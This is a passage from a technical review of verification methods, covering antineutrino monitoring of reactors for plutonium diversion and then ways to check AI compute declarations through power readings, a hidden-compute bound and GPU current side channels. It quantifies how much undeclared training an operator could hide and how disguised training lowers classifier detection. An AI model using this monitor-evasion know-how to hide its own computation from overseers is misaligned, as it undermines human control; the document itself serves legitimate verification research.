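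This would raise an alarm at a false-alarm rate of 5% but not at 1%, where z would have to exceed 2.58. It was only one simulated run, and another with the same 120 kg missing could easily fall on the other side of either threshold.

Helz and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation thousands of times to find the smallest diversion that the test would detect in 90% of cases at the 5% level. The best result was about 80 kg over 540 days, with a detector that recorded every reaction and had no background. With a more realistic efficiency of 20%, but still no background, the test could distinguish a 7% difference in fuel loading over the same period. At the ratio in the worked example, 7% of the core would contain about 280 kg of plutonium. With only 45 days of data, more than half the core could go missing undetected, because the fuel changes too little in that time to give the curve much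 shape.

Even these figures depend on a simple reactor model, in which two fuel rods represent the tens of thousands in a real core. The authors expect that improving the method will require a more detailed model.

### The 8 kg goal

None of these tests comes near the IAEA's goal of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within 90 days at a large power reactor. The 73 kg in Bulaevskaya and Bernstein's scenario is about nine significant quantities. Helz and colleagues' best case is ten significant quantities, and detecting them takes six times as long as the IAEA's 90 days.

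In *Detection of Antineutrinos for Non-Proliferation*, Nieto, Hayes and colleagues (2003) concluded that antineutrinos could reveal gross misuse of a reactor but were unlikely to reveal the loss of enough material for one weapon. They considered a large pressurised-water reactor with about 240 fuel assemblies, each containing about 5 kg of plutonium after three years' use. One or two assemblies could supply enough plutonium for a weapon, but replacing them with fresh fuel would change the antineutrino count by less than 1%. Even replacing an extra tenth of the fuel made only a small difference. When they simulated replacing an extra third, the count shifted by 10%, which would be easily detectable.

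The later simulations support this view. If the effect on the count is proportional to the missing plutonium, 8 kg would have about a ninth of the effect of 73 kg. To detect this smaller change with the same confidence, an inspector would have to reduce the random error by a factor of nine, which requires more than 80 times as many counts. At San Onofre's distance, that means replacing a one-tonne detector with one of over 80 tonnes. The inspector would also have to know the baseline to within roughly 0.1%, and using a larger detector would not guarantee that.

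Bulaevskaya and Bernstein reply that the IAEA does not expect any single instrument to meet the goal. Inspectors already use devices that detect the blue Cherenkov light around spent fuel in its cooling pond. These devices confirm that radioactive fuel is present but do not measure 8 kg quantities of material, and they are useful as one part of a larger system. An antineutrino detector could likewise add an estimate of the fissile material in the whole core to the existing count of fuel assemblies.

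This defence is reasonable, but the authors themselves raise a practical difficulty. To use such estimates in the plant's accounts, inspectors would have to reconcile them with decades of spent fuel in the ponds, which contains many tens of tonnes of fissile material, most of which nobody has measured.

### Smaller reactors and gaps in the inspection record

A fixed goal such as 8 kg is easier to reach at a small reactor, which contains less plutonium. Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2015), in *Antineutrino Reactor Safeguards*, calculated how much easier for a method that uses the antineutrinos' energies as well as their number. For a given type of reactor, the standard error of the measured plutonium mass, in kilograms, is approximately

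δm = 1.9 g L √(P / MT)

L is the distance to the core in metres, P the thermal power in megawatts, M the mass of the detector in tonnes and T the number of days. The factor g is 0.30 for a heavy-water reactor using natural uranium and 0.11 for a pressurised-water reactor. Detecting 8 kg with 90% confidence requires the error to be no more than about 5 kg.

A five-tonne detector 15 m from a 40 MW heavy-water reactor would have an error of about 2.5 kg in its plutonium estimate after 90 days. At 25 m from a 3,400 MW reactor like those at San Onofre, the error would be about 14 kg. The detector would count many more antineutrinos from the larger reactor, so the percentage error would be smaller, but the error in kilograms would be larger because the reactor contains much more plutonium. Christensen, Huber and Jaffke concluded that the method could meet the IAEA's goal at many reactors between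 100 and 1,000 MW, and easily at smaller research and plutonium-production reactors. The goal would be difficult to meet above 1,000 MW, the range that includes most reactors that generate electricity.

The formula describes an ideal detector that records every reaction and has no background. It gives only the measurement error. To conclude that plutonium is missing, the inspector must also know how much the core should contain. The authors assume that any error in this expected amount is small.

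The energy spectrum separates the effects of fuel and power, so this method does not need a declaration of power. It could help when inspectors have lost track of what happened at a reactor. Current safeguards depend on what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras and inspections. Restoring that record after a gap is difficult, expensive and intrusive.

In *Antineutrino monitoring for the Iranian heavy water reactor* (2014), Christensen, Huber and colleagues examined a gap in inspectors' access to the 40 MW reactor at Arak, which could have made about 10 kg of plutonium a year. At the time, it was unclear whether Iran would ever operate the reactor. In their scenario, it has run under inspection for nine months and its core contains 8 kg of plutonium. It then shuts down, and inspectors briefly lose access. When they return, the reactor is running again,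 and they need to know whether the old fuel is still inside.

In the simulation, a detector just outside the building, 17.5 m from the core, could detect a complete change of fuel within about seven days at 90% confidence, and the removal of as little as 1.9 kg of plutonium over 90 days. If the reactor had stayed off, the detector could use the weak emission from long-lived fission products to confirm within 30 days that the irradiated core was still there, provided measurement began within a month of shutdown.

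These results are far better than those for large power reactors, but they depend on a detector of 10 to 15 tonnes that can reject enough background above ground. This is demanding because the Arak reactor, at 17.5 m, would supply each tonne of detector with only about one thirty-fifth of the antineutrinos expected in the ROADSTR estimate. PROSPECT, with one false count per antineutrino, comes closer to what is needed, but Helz and colleagues note that it stood only about 10 m from its reactor.

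The Arak scenario resembles what happened in North Korea. In 1992, the government declared that it had separated about 90 g of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, which it said it had removed from its Yongbyon reactor during a 70-day shutdown in 1989. IAEA samples indicated more reprocessing. If North Korea had replaced the whole core in 1989, it could have obtained as much as 8.8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors could have determined whether it had done so by measuring fuel rods from known positions in the core, but in 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor so quickly that they could no longer tell where the rods had been.

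Christensen, Huber and Jaffke calculated that a five-tonne antineutrino detector at the reactor from the beginning would have determined the plutonium removed in 1989 to within about 2 kg, easily enough to tell 90 g from 8.8 kg. If the detector had arrived only after the first inspection in 1992, measuring the reactor's power and fuel would not have distinguished the two amounts, because by then the power and fuel would have been the same in either case.

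The paper describes one way around this. If North Korea had secretly replaced the core, the reactor would have had to run at up to 18 MW instead of the declared 8 MW to reach the same state by 1992. A detector installed in those years at a small research reactor 1.2 km away could have detected the difference at 3.2 standard deviations whenever that reactor was off. But this calculation ignores background, an omission the paper acknowledges is hard to justify for such a weak signal. The strongest evidence would have come from a detector installed before anyone had reason to dispute the declaration.

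### Fusion plants

The baseline is much simpler at a plant that should contain no fissioning material, because the inspector would look for a signal that should be absent rather than a 1% change in a large one. *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* (Glaser, Goldston and Huber, 2025) considers future fusion power plants, which would produce energy by joining light nuclei. Such a plant normally needs no uranium or plutonium, but if someone introduced uranium, the plant's neutrons could turn it into plutonium. Some of the uranium would also undergo fission and give off antineutrinos.

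The paper simulates a one-tonne detector 25 m from a plant producing 1,500 MW of fusion power, and compares two designs for the blanket, the layer that surrounds the hot fuel and absorbs its neutrons. With either design, it was easy to detect the production of 8 kg of plutonium in a month. If the detector recorded no sign of fission for 90 days, an inspector could conclude that the plant had made no more than 1.8 kg of plutonium with a lead-lithium blanket, or 4.7 kg with a molten-salt one. Both limits are for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The molten-salt limit is weaker because neutrons make the fluorine in the salt radioactive, and it then emits antineutrinos too.

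Measuring for longer lowers the highest production rate that could escape notice, but only with the square root of the time, so the total that could accumulate unnoticed still rises. After 360 days, that total is 3.7 kg for the lead-lithium design and 9.9 kg for the molten-salt one. On its own, the detector could rule out the production of 8 kg for up to 1,609 days in the first design but only 237 in the second. An inspector would therefore need another source of information to exclude slow production over the life of a plant.

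### Use in practice

The people who would use these detectors have shown little interest in them for today's reactors. In *Nu Tools*, Akindele, Bowden and colleagues (2021) spent two years studying possible uses for the US National Nuclear Security Administration and interviewed 41 experts, including safeguards practitioners, reactor operators and policy specialists. The study found that for the great majority of reactors under IAEA safeguards, practitioners were satisfied with their existing tools and saw no specific role for antineutrinos. Bowden, Huber and other physicists who had long worked on the technique co-wrote the study, so hostility to it is unlikely to explain the finding.

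Inspectors at power reactors rarely measure power or burnup directly, and do not feel they need to, mainly because fuel assemblies are easy to count and keep under surveillance. The IAEA does measure the power of a few research reactors, but it already has a cheaper method than antineutrino detection, based on the flow and temperature of the cooling water.

Some of the interviewees' confidence seems questionable. Akindele and colleagues note documented cases in which the IAEA failed to detect misuse of research reactors. Of the 222 research reactors then operating, 40 had a thermal power above 10 MW, the level at which plutonium production becomes a significant concern. Even so, the interviewees generally did not think the IAEA treated these reactors as a priority.

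Cost is another obstacle. A demonstration detector cost $1 million to $5 million, while the IAEA was spending about $100,000 on equipment per reactor site over five years. The agency would also have to train staff and maintain the detectors, and might need to amend its agreements with states. Akindele and colleagues concluded that a detector could pay for itself under current safeguards only if it replaced existing equipment and reduced the number of inspections. Before adopting one, practitioners would want to see a full-scale prototype working in realistic conditions.

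The interviewees saw more promise in new types of reactor and in future nuclear agreements. In a molten-salt reactor, for example, the fuel is a liquid, so inspectors have no assemblies to count. Parties to a new agreement might also accept a detector outside the building more readily than instruments connected to the plant. But the interviewees would want the detector as close as possible, since moving it from 25 m to 100 m would cut the signal to a sixteenth while leaving the background about the same.

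Recent publications still describe safeguards as a potential application of antineutrino detectors and report no routine use by the IAEA. In 2025, Abrahão and colleagues wrote that the agency and neutrino physicists had together identified promising uses. In Brazil, physicists are running a detector in a shipping container 25 m from the Angra II power reactor. The *Latin American HECAP Physics Briefing Book 2025* (2026) reports that they have seen an excess of events, which they attribute to antineutrinos, and lists contributing to IAEA safeguards among the experiment's aims.

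## Estimating how much computation ran from the energy used

An inspector can test a data centre's declaration by comparing a power reading with the electricity that the declared computation should have used. Calculating that electricity takes only a few multiplications and divisions, but the result depends heavily on how efficiently the chips worked. Estimating the number of operations from a power reading is much harder.

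### From declared operations to electricity

When nobody has counted the operations in a training run, researchers can estimate them from the time the chips spent on it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the formula as

operations = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the average share of that peak it achieves. An inspector who has the declared total can reverse the formula to estimate the energy the run should have used. The inspector divides the total by the peak speed and the utilisation to get the chip-hours, then multiplies these by the power each chip draws.

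Suppose an operator declares a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size of California's threshold, on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s, but that figure applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers in a fixed pattern.

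1. At 40% utilisation, each chip does 396 trillion operations a second.
2. Dividing 10^26 by that speed gives 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.
3. At 1.05 kW per chip, including the chip's share of the rest of the server, the run uses about 74 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

With 100,000 chips, the run would take 29 days and draw 105 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that the largest training runs now exceed 100 MW, so this size is realistic.

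The table repeats the calculation for other utilisations.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Energy at 1.05 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 62 million | 66 GWh |
| 40% | 70 million | 74 GWh |
| 35% | 80 million | 84 GWh |
| 21% | 134 million | 140 GWh |

Varying the assumed utilisation between 35% and 45% changes the baseline by about a quarter of the middle estimate. Real runs vary more than that. The five Romanian-language models in *Neurograf v1* (2026) took 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP and 5,682 chip-hours on four H100s, or about 45% of peak. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 21% for the main stage of training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. *EngGPT2* (2026) also reports an average of 21%, on up to 512 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and utilisation fell to 8% in a later stage of training. An inspector who assumed 40% for every run could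 therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more about how long the chips should have been working.

The inspector also needs to know which operations the operator counted. Utilisation figures like Beam's include only the operations that the model mathematically requires. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. These repeated operations use electricity, but they are missing from a declaration that includes only the required ones.

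### How much power training draws

The 1.05 kW in the example comes from *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024). The team measured the power drawn by one node, a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory, from the rack's power distribution unit, outside the server. In a stress test that kept all the processors busy, the node drew about 8.4 kW, or 1.05 kW per chip, compared with the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW for the node. Training a language model with 13 billion weights drew a median of 7.9 kW.

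An inspector who relied on the manufacturer's rating would expect the run in the example to use 90 GWh instead of 74. Undeclared computation adds to the energy used, so the inspector looks for a reading above the expected figure. If that figure were a fifth too high, about a fifth more computation than declared could run before the reading looked suspicious.

Latif and colleagues also found that the same training task can use very different amounts of energy. They trained an image classifier twice, changing only the batch size, which is the number of pictures the chips process before each adjustment of the weights. Both runs made 200 passes through the same pictures and performed about the same number of operations. With batches of 512, training took nearly 27 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours (kWh). With batches of 4,096, it took just over five hours and used 30 kWh, about a quarter as much.

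Part of the fourfold difference comes from the 1.86 kW that the node drew even when idle, which adds up to about 50 kWh over the longer run and 10 kWh over the shorter one. The chips were also only 36% busy on average with the smaller batches, compared with 77% with the larger ones. An operator training a large language model would normally try to avoid such waste, so an inspector would probably see a smaller difference between two well-run training runs.

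In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined these measurements with published benchmark runs on up to 64 nodes. Even the heaviest workloads averaged no more than 76% of the rated power. The team fitted a curve that predicts a node's average power from the number of operations it does in each training step. Energy estimates from the curve were off by about 11% on average, compared with 27% for estimates based on the chips' rated power and 37% for those based on the node's rated power. On four workloads not used to fit the curve, the average error was about 5%.

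These errors are small partly because Newkirk and colleagues multiplied the predicted power by each run's actual running time. An inspector who has only a declared number of operations would also have to estimate the running time, which would add the uncertainty in utilisation to the 11%.

In the benchmark data, energy use also rose with the number of nodes. Fine-tuning the same 70-billion-weight language model to the same quality used 3.4 kWh on one node, 5.4 kWh on eight and 12.1 kWh on 64. These runs lasted half an hour or less, and the number of operations may have differed between them, so the comparison is rough. Still, if a declaration gave the model and the result but not the number of nodes, the expected energy would be quite uncertain.

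An inspector who knows the details of the work can relate power to computation more precisely. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, made nearly 3,000 short training runs on six types of graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation. They varied the model, the batch size and the number format, which is how many bits represent each number and how they are arranged. For a given chip, format and batch size, power rose almost linearly with the rate of useful operations, and a straight line predicted power to within about 1% on average. A single line per chip for all formats and batch sizes had an average error of around 10%.

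The same error in power causes a larger percentage error when an inspector works backwards from power to computation. On the A100, each extra percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 W. The single line for that chip was off by 11% on average, or about 34 W at the 307 W the chip drew with the largest batches. An extra seven or eight points of utilisation would add the same amount of power. The chip was achieving only 28% utilisation, so the inspector's estimate of the computation could be wrong by about a quarter.

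The relationship between energy and computation breaks down when the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. With a batch size of one, the A100 achieved 0.4% of its peak but still drew 189 W. It did about a seventieth as many useful operations per second as with the largest batches while drawing more than half as much power, so each operation took roughly 40 times as much energy. Enskat and Wiesner expect a similar problem with inference, where generating text one piece at a time also depends heavily on memory.

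An inspector would also have to update the conversion for each generation of hardware. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year. At that rate, a chip two years newer does almost twice as many operations with the same electricity.

### From a power reading back to the number of operations

In 2026, small experiments began to estimate FLOP directly from sensor readings. On a single-board computer with a small Nvidia GPU, an estimator calibrated on workloads of known size was off by 4.5% on average on other workloads of the same kind. On two older data-centre GPUs, the best estimator had a median error of about 10%, rising to about 25% on workloads designed to mislead it. The workloads were short imitations of training on random data. The readings came from sensors on the boards.

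Counters inside the chip offer another way to estimate computation. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes how a company can calculate utilisation across all its machines from each chip's clock speed and the activity of its matrix-multiplication circuits. This helps an operator, but the counters do not give an inspector an independent signal.

A power meter outside the chip avoids that problem but gives much less information. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the starting point is a simple equation:

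P = rF + P₀

P is the power, F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead, the power the machine would draw without doing any operations, for example because of circuit leakage or cooling. The meter measures P, but the inspector wants to know F and knows neither r nor P₀ exactly.

A single power reading fits many workloads. If 200 W goes into computation, the chip could be doing 200 trillion operations a second at 1 picojoule (10^-12 joules) each, or 100 trillion at 2 picojoules each. In the worked example for the H100, 74 GWh for 10^26 operations comes to about 2.7 picojoules per operation, but that figure includes the whole server's energy use and holds only for the assumed utilisation.

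Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy per operation can vary on an A100. They repeated one matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI, in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. They knew the exact number of operations from the size of the matrices, so they could divide the measured energy by that number. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. By comparison, the energy released per fission differs by only about 5% among the four isotopes that matter in a reactor.

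The table gives the effect of each factor with the others held constant.

| What changes | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit floating-point to 8-bit integer | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers being multiplied | 1.88 |
| Use of memory inside or outside the processor | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5 (estimate, not measured) |

Number format affects energy use most because multiplying longer numbers takes more circuitry. The numbers' values also matter because a circuit uses energy when its bits switch between 0 and 1, and some data cause more switching than others. Memory had little effect here because the chip did many operations on each number it fetched. Kimpson and colleagues expect memory to matter much more in work that depends on it, which agrees with what Enskat and Wiesner found at a batch size of one.

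The energy per operation scales with the square of the voltage. Voltage normally rises and falls with the chip's clock speed, but the computing platform did not let the researchers set the clock. They therefore took the factor of 1.5 from general knowledge of such chips, and the measured factor of 25 does not include it.

### The computation that a reading cannot exclude

Even with this much variation, a power reading limits how much undeclared work could have run, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues express this limit as β, the hidden-compute bound. It is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the reading cannot exclude, divided by the number of operations the machine could do in the same period in the declared format. If β is 0.2, undeclared work equal to a fifth of the machine's capacity could have run without raising the energy total above what the declared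 work could explain.

The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that nobody has tampered with it. It also assumes that the declared work ran, and in the declared number format, which the inspector would have to confirm by another method. β therefore applies only to work done on top of what the operator declared, not to a machine that was training a model when the operator had declared inference.

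The inspector raises an alarm only if the total energy exceeds the most the declared work could have used, assuming the highest overhead. In this idealised test, an honest operator never causes a false alarm. But the inspector must accept any lower total, even though the declared work may have used much less than the maximum and left energy for undeclared work.

Two limits apply to that something else. One is energy, since undeclared operations can use only the difference between the highest total the inspector would accept and what the declared work and overhead actually used. The other is capacity, because the undeclared work must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. β is the smaller of the two:

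energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_u + ΔP₀ / (r_u × F_max)

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. Each declared operation uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and r_u is the least energy an undeclared operation can use. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead, F_max is the machine's peak speed in the declared format, and γ is how many times faster the machine can run in the undeclared work's format than in the declared one.

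For declared work in a 16-bit format, Kimpson and colleagues measured an energy use of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. This range is much narrower than the factor of 25 because they assume that the inspector has checked the format. They found that an additional operation on a machine that was already on used as little as 0.51 picojoules, for 8-bit integers. This figure excludes the power that the machine would have drawn anyway.

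To find the overhead, the researchers measured the chip's power draw in several idle states, from completely cold to just after heavy work, and recorded between 62.9 and 96.2 W. After allowing 5% for meter error, they put the uncertainty at 41.2 W. The A100's peak is 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format and twice that with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2.

With these values, the energy limit is

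h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) = 2.14h + 0.26

and the capacity limit is 2(1 − h). The energy limit rises with the amount of declared work, because more declared work means more uncertainty about the energy it used. The capacity limit falls, because more declared work leaves less free time.

| Share of capacity used by declared work (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
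| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both limits equal 1.16 when h is 0.42. This is the paper's main result and the worst case for the inspector.

The same figure can be expressed in watts. At 42% of capacity, the declared work is about 131 trillion operations a second, which could take anywhere from 144 to 287 W. That range leaves 143 W of uncertainty, and the overhead adds another 41 W. The total, 184 W, is enough for about 361 trillion operations a second at 0.51 picojoules each, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak.

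A value above 1 means the reading cannot rule out more undeclared operations than the chip could have done in the declared format over the whole period. This is possible because the A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the 58% of the period left free, it could do 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period.

The worst case is close to the 40% utilisation in the H100 example, so an inspector could not dismiss it as unusual. However, a chip training at 40% utilisation spends part of the other 60% of the time waiting for memory or for other chips, so not all of that time is free for other work. The capacity limit ignores these delays and uses the manufacturer's peak speeds. With the lower speeds that Kimpson and colleagues reached on their chip, β falls to 0.91.

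The 1.16 is an upper limit calculated from separate measurements. It combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive undeclared work, and a real machine may not be able to achieve all three at once. In an experiment on an A100, undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity ran without raising an alarm, so the true worst case for this test on that chip should be between 0.41 and 1.16.

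Even the lower figure is large compared with the differences physicists try to detect at reactors. Collecting data for longer would not reduce the uncertainty much, because most of it comes from the energy per operation and the overhead.

### How extra information changes the bound

An inspector could reduce β by learning more about the declared work, the overhead or the kind of undeclared work that matters. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the results in the table, where each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

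| What the inspector knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy used by the declared work, from running it again at a known clock speed and voltage | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least 2.53 picojoules per operation | 0.071 |
| The chip was never in its cold idle state | 0.059 |

For the second row, the inspector reruns the declared work on trusted hardware and measures the energy. This replaces the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation with one measured value. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips use exactly the same energy. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, somewhat more than the 2 to 3% variation they had found among A100s. They did not measure the difference between types of chip. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules per operation, β would be about 0.54.

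The inspector needs to know the clock speed and voltage at which the operator's chips ran. Without the clock speed, the energy measured in the second run may not apply to the first, and β is then about 1, hardly better than without running the work again. According to the paper, no method for establishing the clock speed is ready for use in an inspection. In principle, an antenna near the rack might pick up the clock's frequency, and the inspector could then work out the voltage from the chip's known settings.

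Once the inspector has measured the declared work accurately, overhead becomes the main source of uncertainty, accounting for about 0.26 of the remaining 0.34. Measuring the chip's idle power more accurately would therefore help more than further refining the measurement of the declared work.

The third row gives the largest improvement, but it depends on a doubtful assumption. The lowest figure, 0.51 picojoules per operation, came from multiplying matrices filled with zeros, which produces nothing useful. To find a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues ran a layer of Pythia, an openly available language model, on real text. They tried two versions of the calculation, in which each additional operation took 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules. They adopted 2.53 picojoules, the lower confidence limit for the first version.

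This is nearly five times the energy per operation with zeros, so the same spare energy allows only about a fifth as many operations. But as the paper acknowledges, two versions of one layer do not establish a minimum for all useful work. The layer also used more energy per operation than any of the plain 16-bit matrix multiplications, even though most of its multiplications used the 8-bit format, which takes less energy. This suggests that the 2.53 picojoules partly reflect how the researchers programmed the layer, and that other useful work could use less energy per operation. With half that energy per operation, the same formula gives a β of about 0.14 instead of 0.071.

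The last improvement is small but easier to justify, because a chip working throughout the period cannot be in the cold state that gave the lowest overhead. Excluding that state narrows the uncertainty in the overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 W. If the inspector could measure the overhead directly, leaving only the meter's 5% error, β would fall further, to about 0.03.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider undeclared work that uses a 16-bit format. They argue that an operator secretly training a leading model would probably need such a format, because 8-bit integers are not precise enough. Each undeclared operation then uses at least 0.76 picojoules and the chip has no speed advantage, so β falls from 1.16 to 0.66. If the inspector has also rerun the declared work at a known clock speed, β falls to 0.23.

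This argument is reasonable for the A100 but may be weaker for newer chips. The H100 supports an 8-bit floating-point format, which can represent a wider range of values than 8-bit integers. The chip's peak speed in this format is twice its 16-bit peak. Epoch AI expects training to move towards lower-precision formats. An inspector of newer hardware might therefore have to allow for undeclared 8-bit training at twice the declared format's speed.

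### From one chip to a data centre

All the measured values behind β come from one model of chip, the A100. Band edges measured on three other A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%, so the results are unlikely to depend on one unusual chip. The formulas also apply to other hardware, but using the figure of 1.16 for an H100 or B300 would require measuring energy use on those chips.

The clock speed is a more serious gap. It stayed within about 3% of a constant value while Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy needed for declared work. An operator who controls the clock could run the chip over a wider range of speeds, so the energy needed for declared work could vary more than they found, and the minimum energy for an undeclared operation might be less than 0.51 picojoules. The real bound for an A100 could therefore be higher than 1.16, although it cannot exceed 2 because of the capacity limit.

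The energy readings also came from a counter inside the chip, so an inspector could not treat them as independent. The researchers used the counter for laboratory measurements and assumed it was accurate to within 5%, the tolerance Nvidia gives for the power readings of older chips. A separate meter on the power cable would also measure power conversion losses and the electricity used for cooling. Both would make the overhead more uncertain and so increase β.

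Kimpson and colleagues used only the total energy over a period. Moment-to-moment changes in power might also help an inspector recognise the kind of work, but the paper leaves that question open.

No one has published a bound of this kind for a whole facility either. An inspector cannot multiply the result for one chip by the number of chips, because each chip has its own workload, free time and overhead, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them. Shared cooling and power supplies make it even harder to tell how much of the total energy each chip used.

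## Checking a processor's electrical current against its declared work

A GPU's total energy use sets only a loose limit on how many operations it performed. But its current rises and falls thousands of times a second, in patterns that depend on the work. In 2026, researchers began to test whether an inspector could use these patterns to tell what kind of work a GPU is doing and whether that work matches the declaration.

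### A coil around the supply cable

A current in a wire produces a magnetic field that changes with the current. A Rogowski coil, a loop of finely wound wire that closes around a cable, turns those changes into a voltage without touching the metal inside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put one around the supply cable of an H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Their probe produced 50 millivolts per ampere, and they recorded the signal about ten million times a second.

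A steady current produces a steady magnetic field, which induces no voltage in the coil. The coil therefore cannot measure average power or help narrow the hidden-compute bound β, which depends on total energy. This probe responded only to fluctuations faster than 34 Hz. It still shows slower changes indirectly, because the strength of the fast fluctuations changes as the GPU moves between phases of its work.

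The inspector owns the coil and the recorder, so the readings never pass through the operator's software. However, Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

The idea of checking a processor's current against its declared work comes from research on attacks. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) showed that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable can reveal the structure of the neural network it is running. An inspector needs much less detail, only enough to distinguish training from other work.

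### The pattern of a training step

Training repeats the same step many times, and each step has three phases. In the forward pass, the GPU runs some data through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, it calculates how much each weight contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In the optimiser update, it changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass.

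The optimiser update is the easiest phase to recognise. It does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed probably limits it, and the current briefly fluctuates less. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, fluctuations above 20 kHz typically made up about 1.5% of the signal's power during the update, compared with about 0.4% during the forward pass, the backward pass or inference, although the phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz.

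Energy use is another possible clue. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text because of the backward pass. This is a physical constraint, but an inspector can use it directly only if they know how much text the GPU processed.

Knowing how heavily the work loads the arithmetic circuits and the memory is also not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tested an H100 in 286 settings that involved no training, most of them ordinary inference. In 101 of these, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. They concluded that a detector also has to use changes over time.

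### Learning from labelled examples

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings. For 680 of them, they ran inference and three versions of training on seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, recording each combination ten times. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle GPU.

The researchers calculated 30 features from each recording, such as the share of the signal's power in each frequency band and how often the signal became quiet. None of the features depended on the signal's absolute strength. They then fitted random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. One forest separated AI work from everything else, and another separated training from inference.

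When tested on models it had not been fitted to, this classifier put 97% of the recordings in the right class. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. With about 38,000 readings a second instead of ten million, the classifier was still right about 95% of the time.

The test conditions were favourable. Each recording contained one workload running in a loop, and every training recording included at least one complete optimiser update. In the inference recordings, the GPU processed prompts but generated no text, so the test left out much of what a GPU does when it serves a chatbot.

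Rahman and Tajdari reached a similar accuracy with readings from inside the chip. They recorded nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, on nine types of GPU ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Their classifier correctly identified whether a GPU was training in 98.2% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. When they fitted it to eight types of GPU and tested it on ordinary workloads on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time, whichever type they left out.

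This is much broader evidence than recordings from a single H200. But the operator's software reports the on-chip readings, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if secure hardware protects the readings, the channel that carries them and the program that analyses them. According to Kimpson and colleagues, such protection does not yet exist.

Rahman and Tajdari also compared the GPU's power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket of a desktop computer. During ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 W for each extra watt the GPU reported. This is good evidence that the sensor was accurate on a machine that had not been tampered with, but it cannot show what a dishonest operator's software would report. During some disguised training, the wall meter also recorded heavy activity elsewhere in the computer that the GPU's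 readings missed.

For the hardest type of disguised training to recognise, detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's test and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. In the latter, an added rule restored detection to at least 98% but caused some extra false alarms on new recordings.

### Learning only from declared work

Both of these classifiers need examples of AI training, and they work best on disguises included in those examples. The reactor tests instead check whether the measurement fits the declaration, without starting from a catalogue of ways to misuse a reactor. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tries the same approach on a GPU and is the closest published counterpart to the reactor tests.

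Kimpson used the same kind of coil to record 23.4 hours of an H200's supply current. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and staying idle.

1. The inspector records the declared work on several days, cuts the recordings into five-second windows and calculates 25 features for each window. As in Gargiulo and Kulp's study, none of the features depends on the signal's absolute strength.
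2. The inspector fits a model to these windows alone. The model gives any new window a score, which is higher the less it resembles the declared work.
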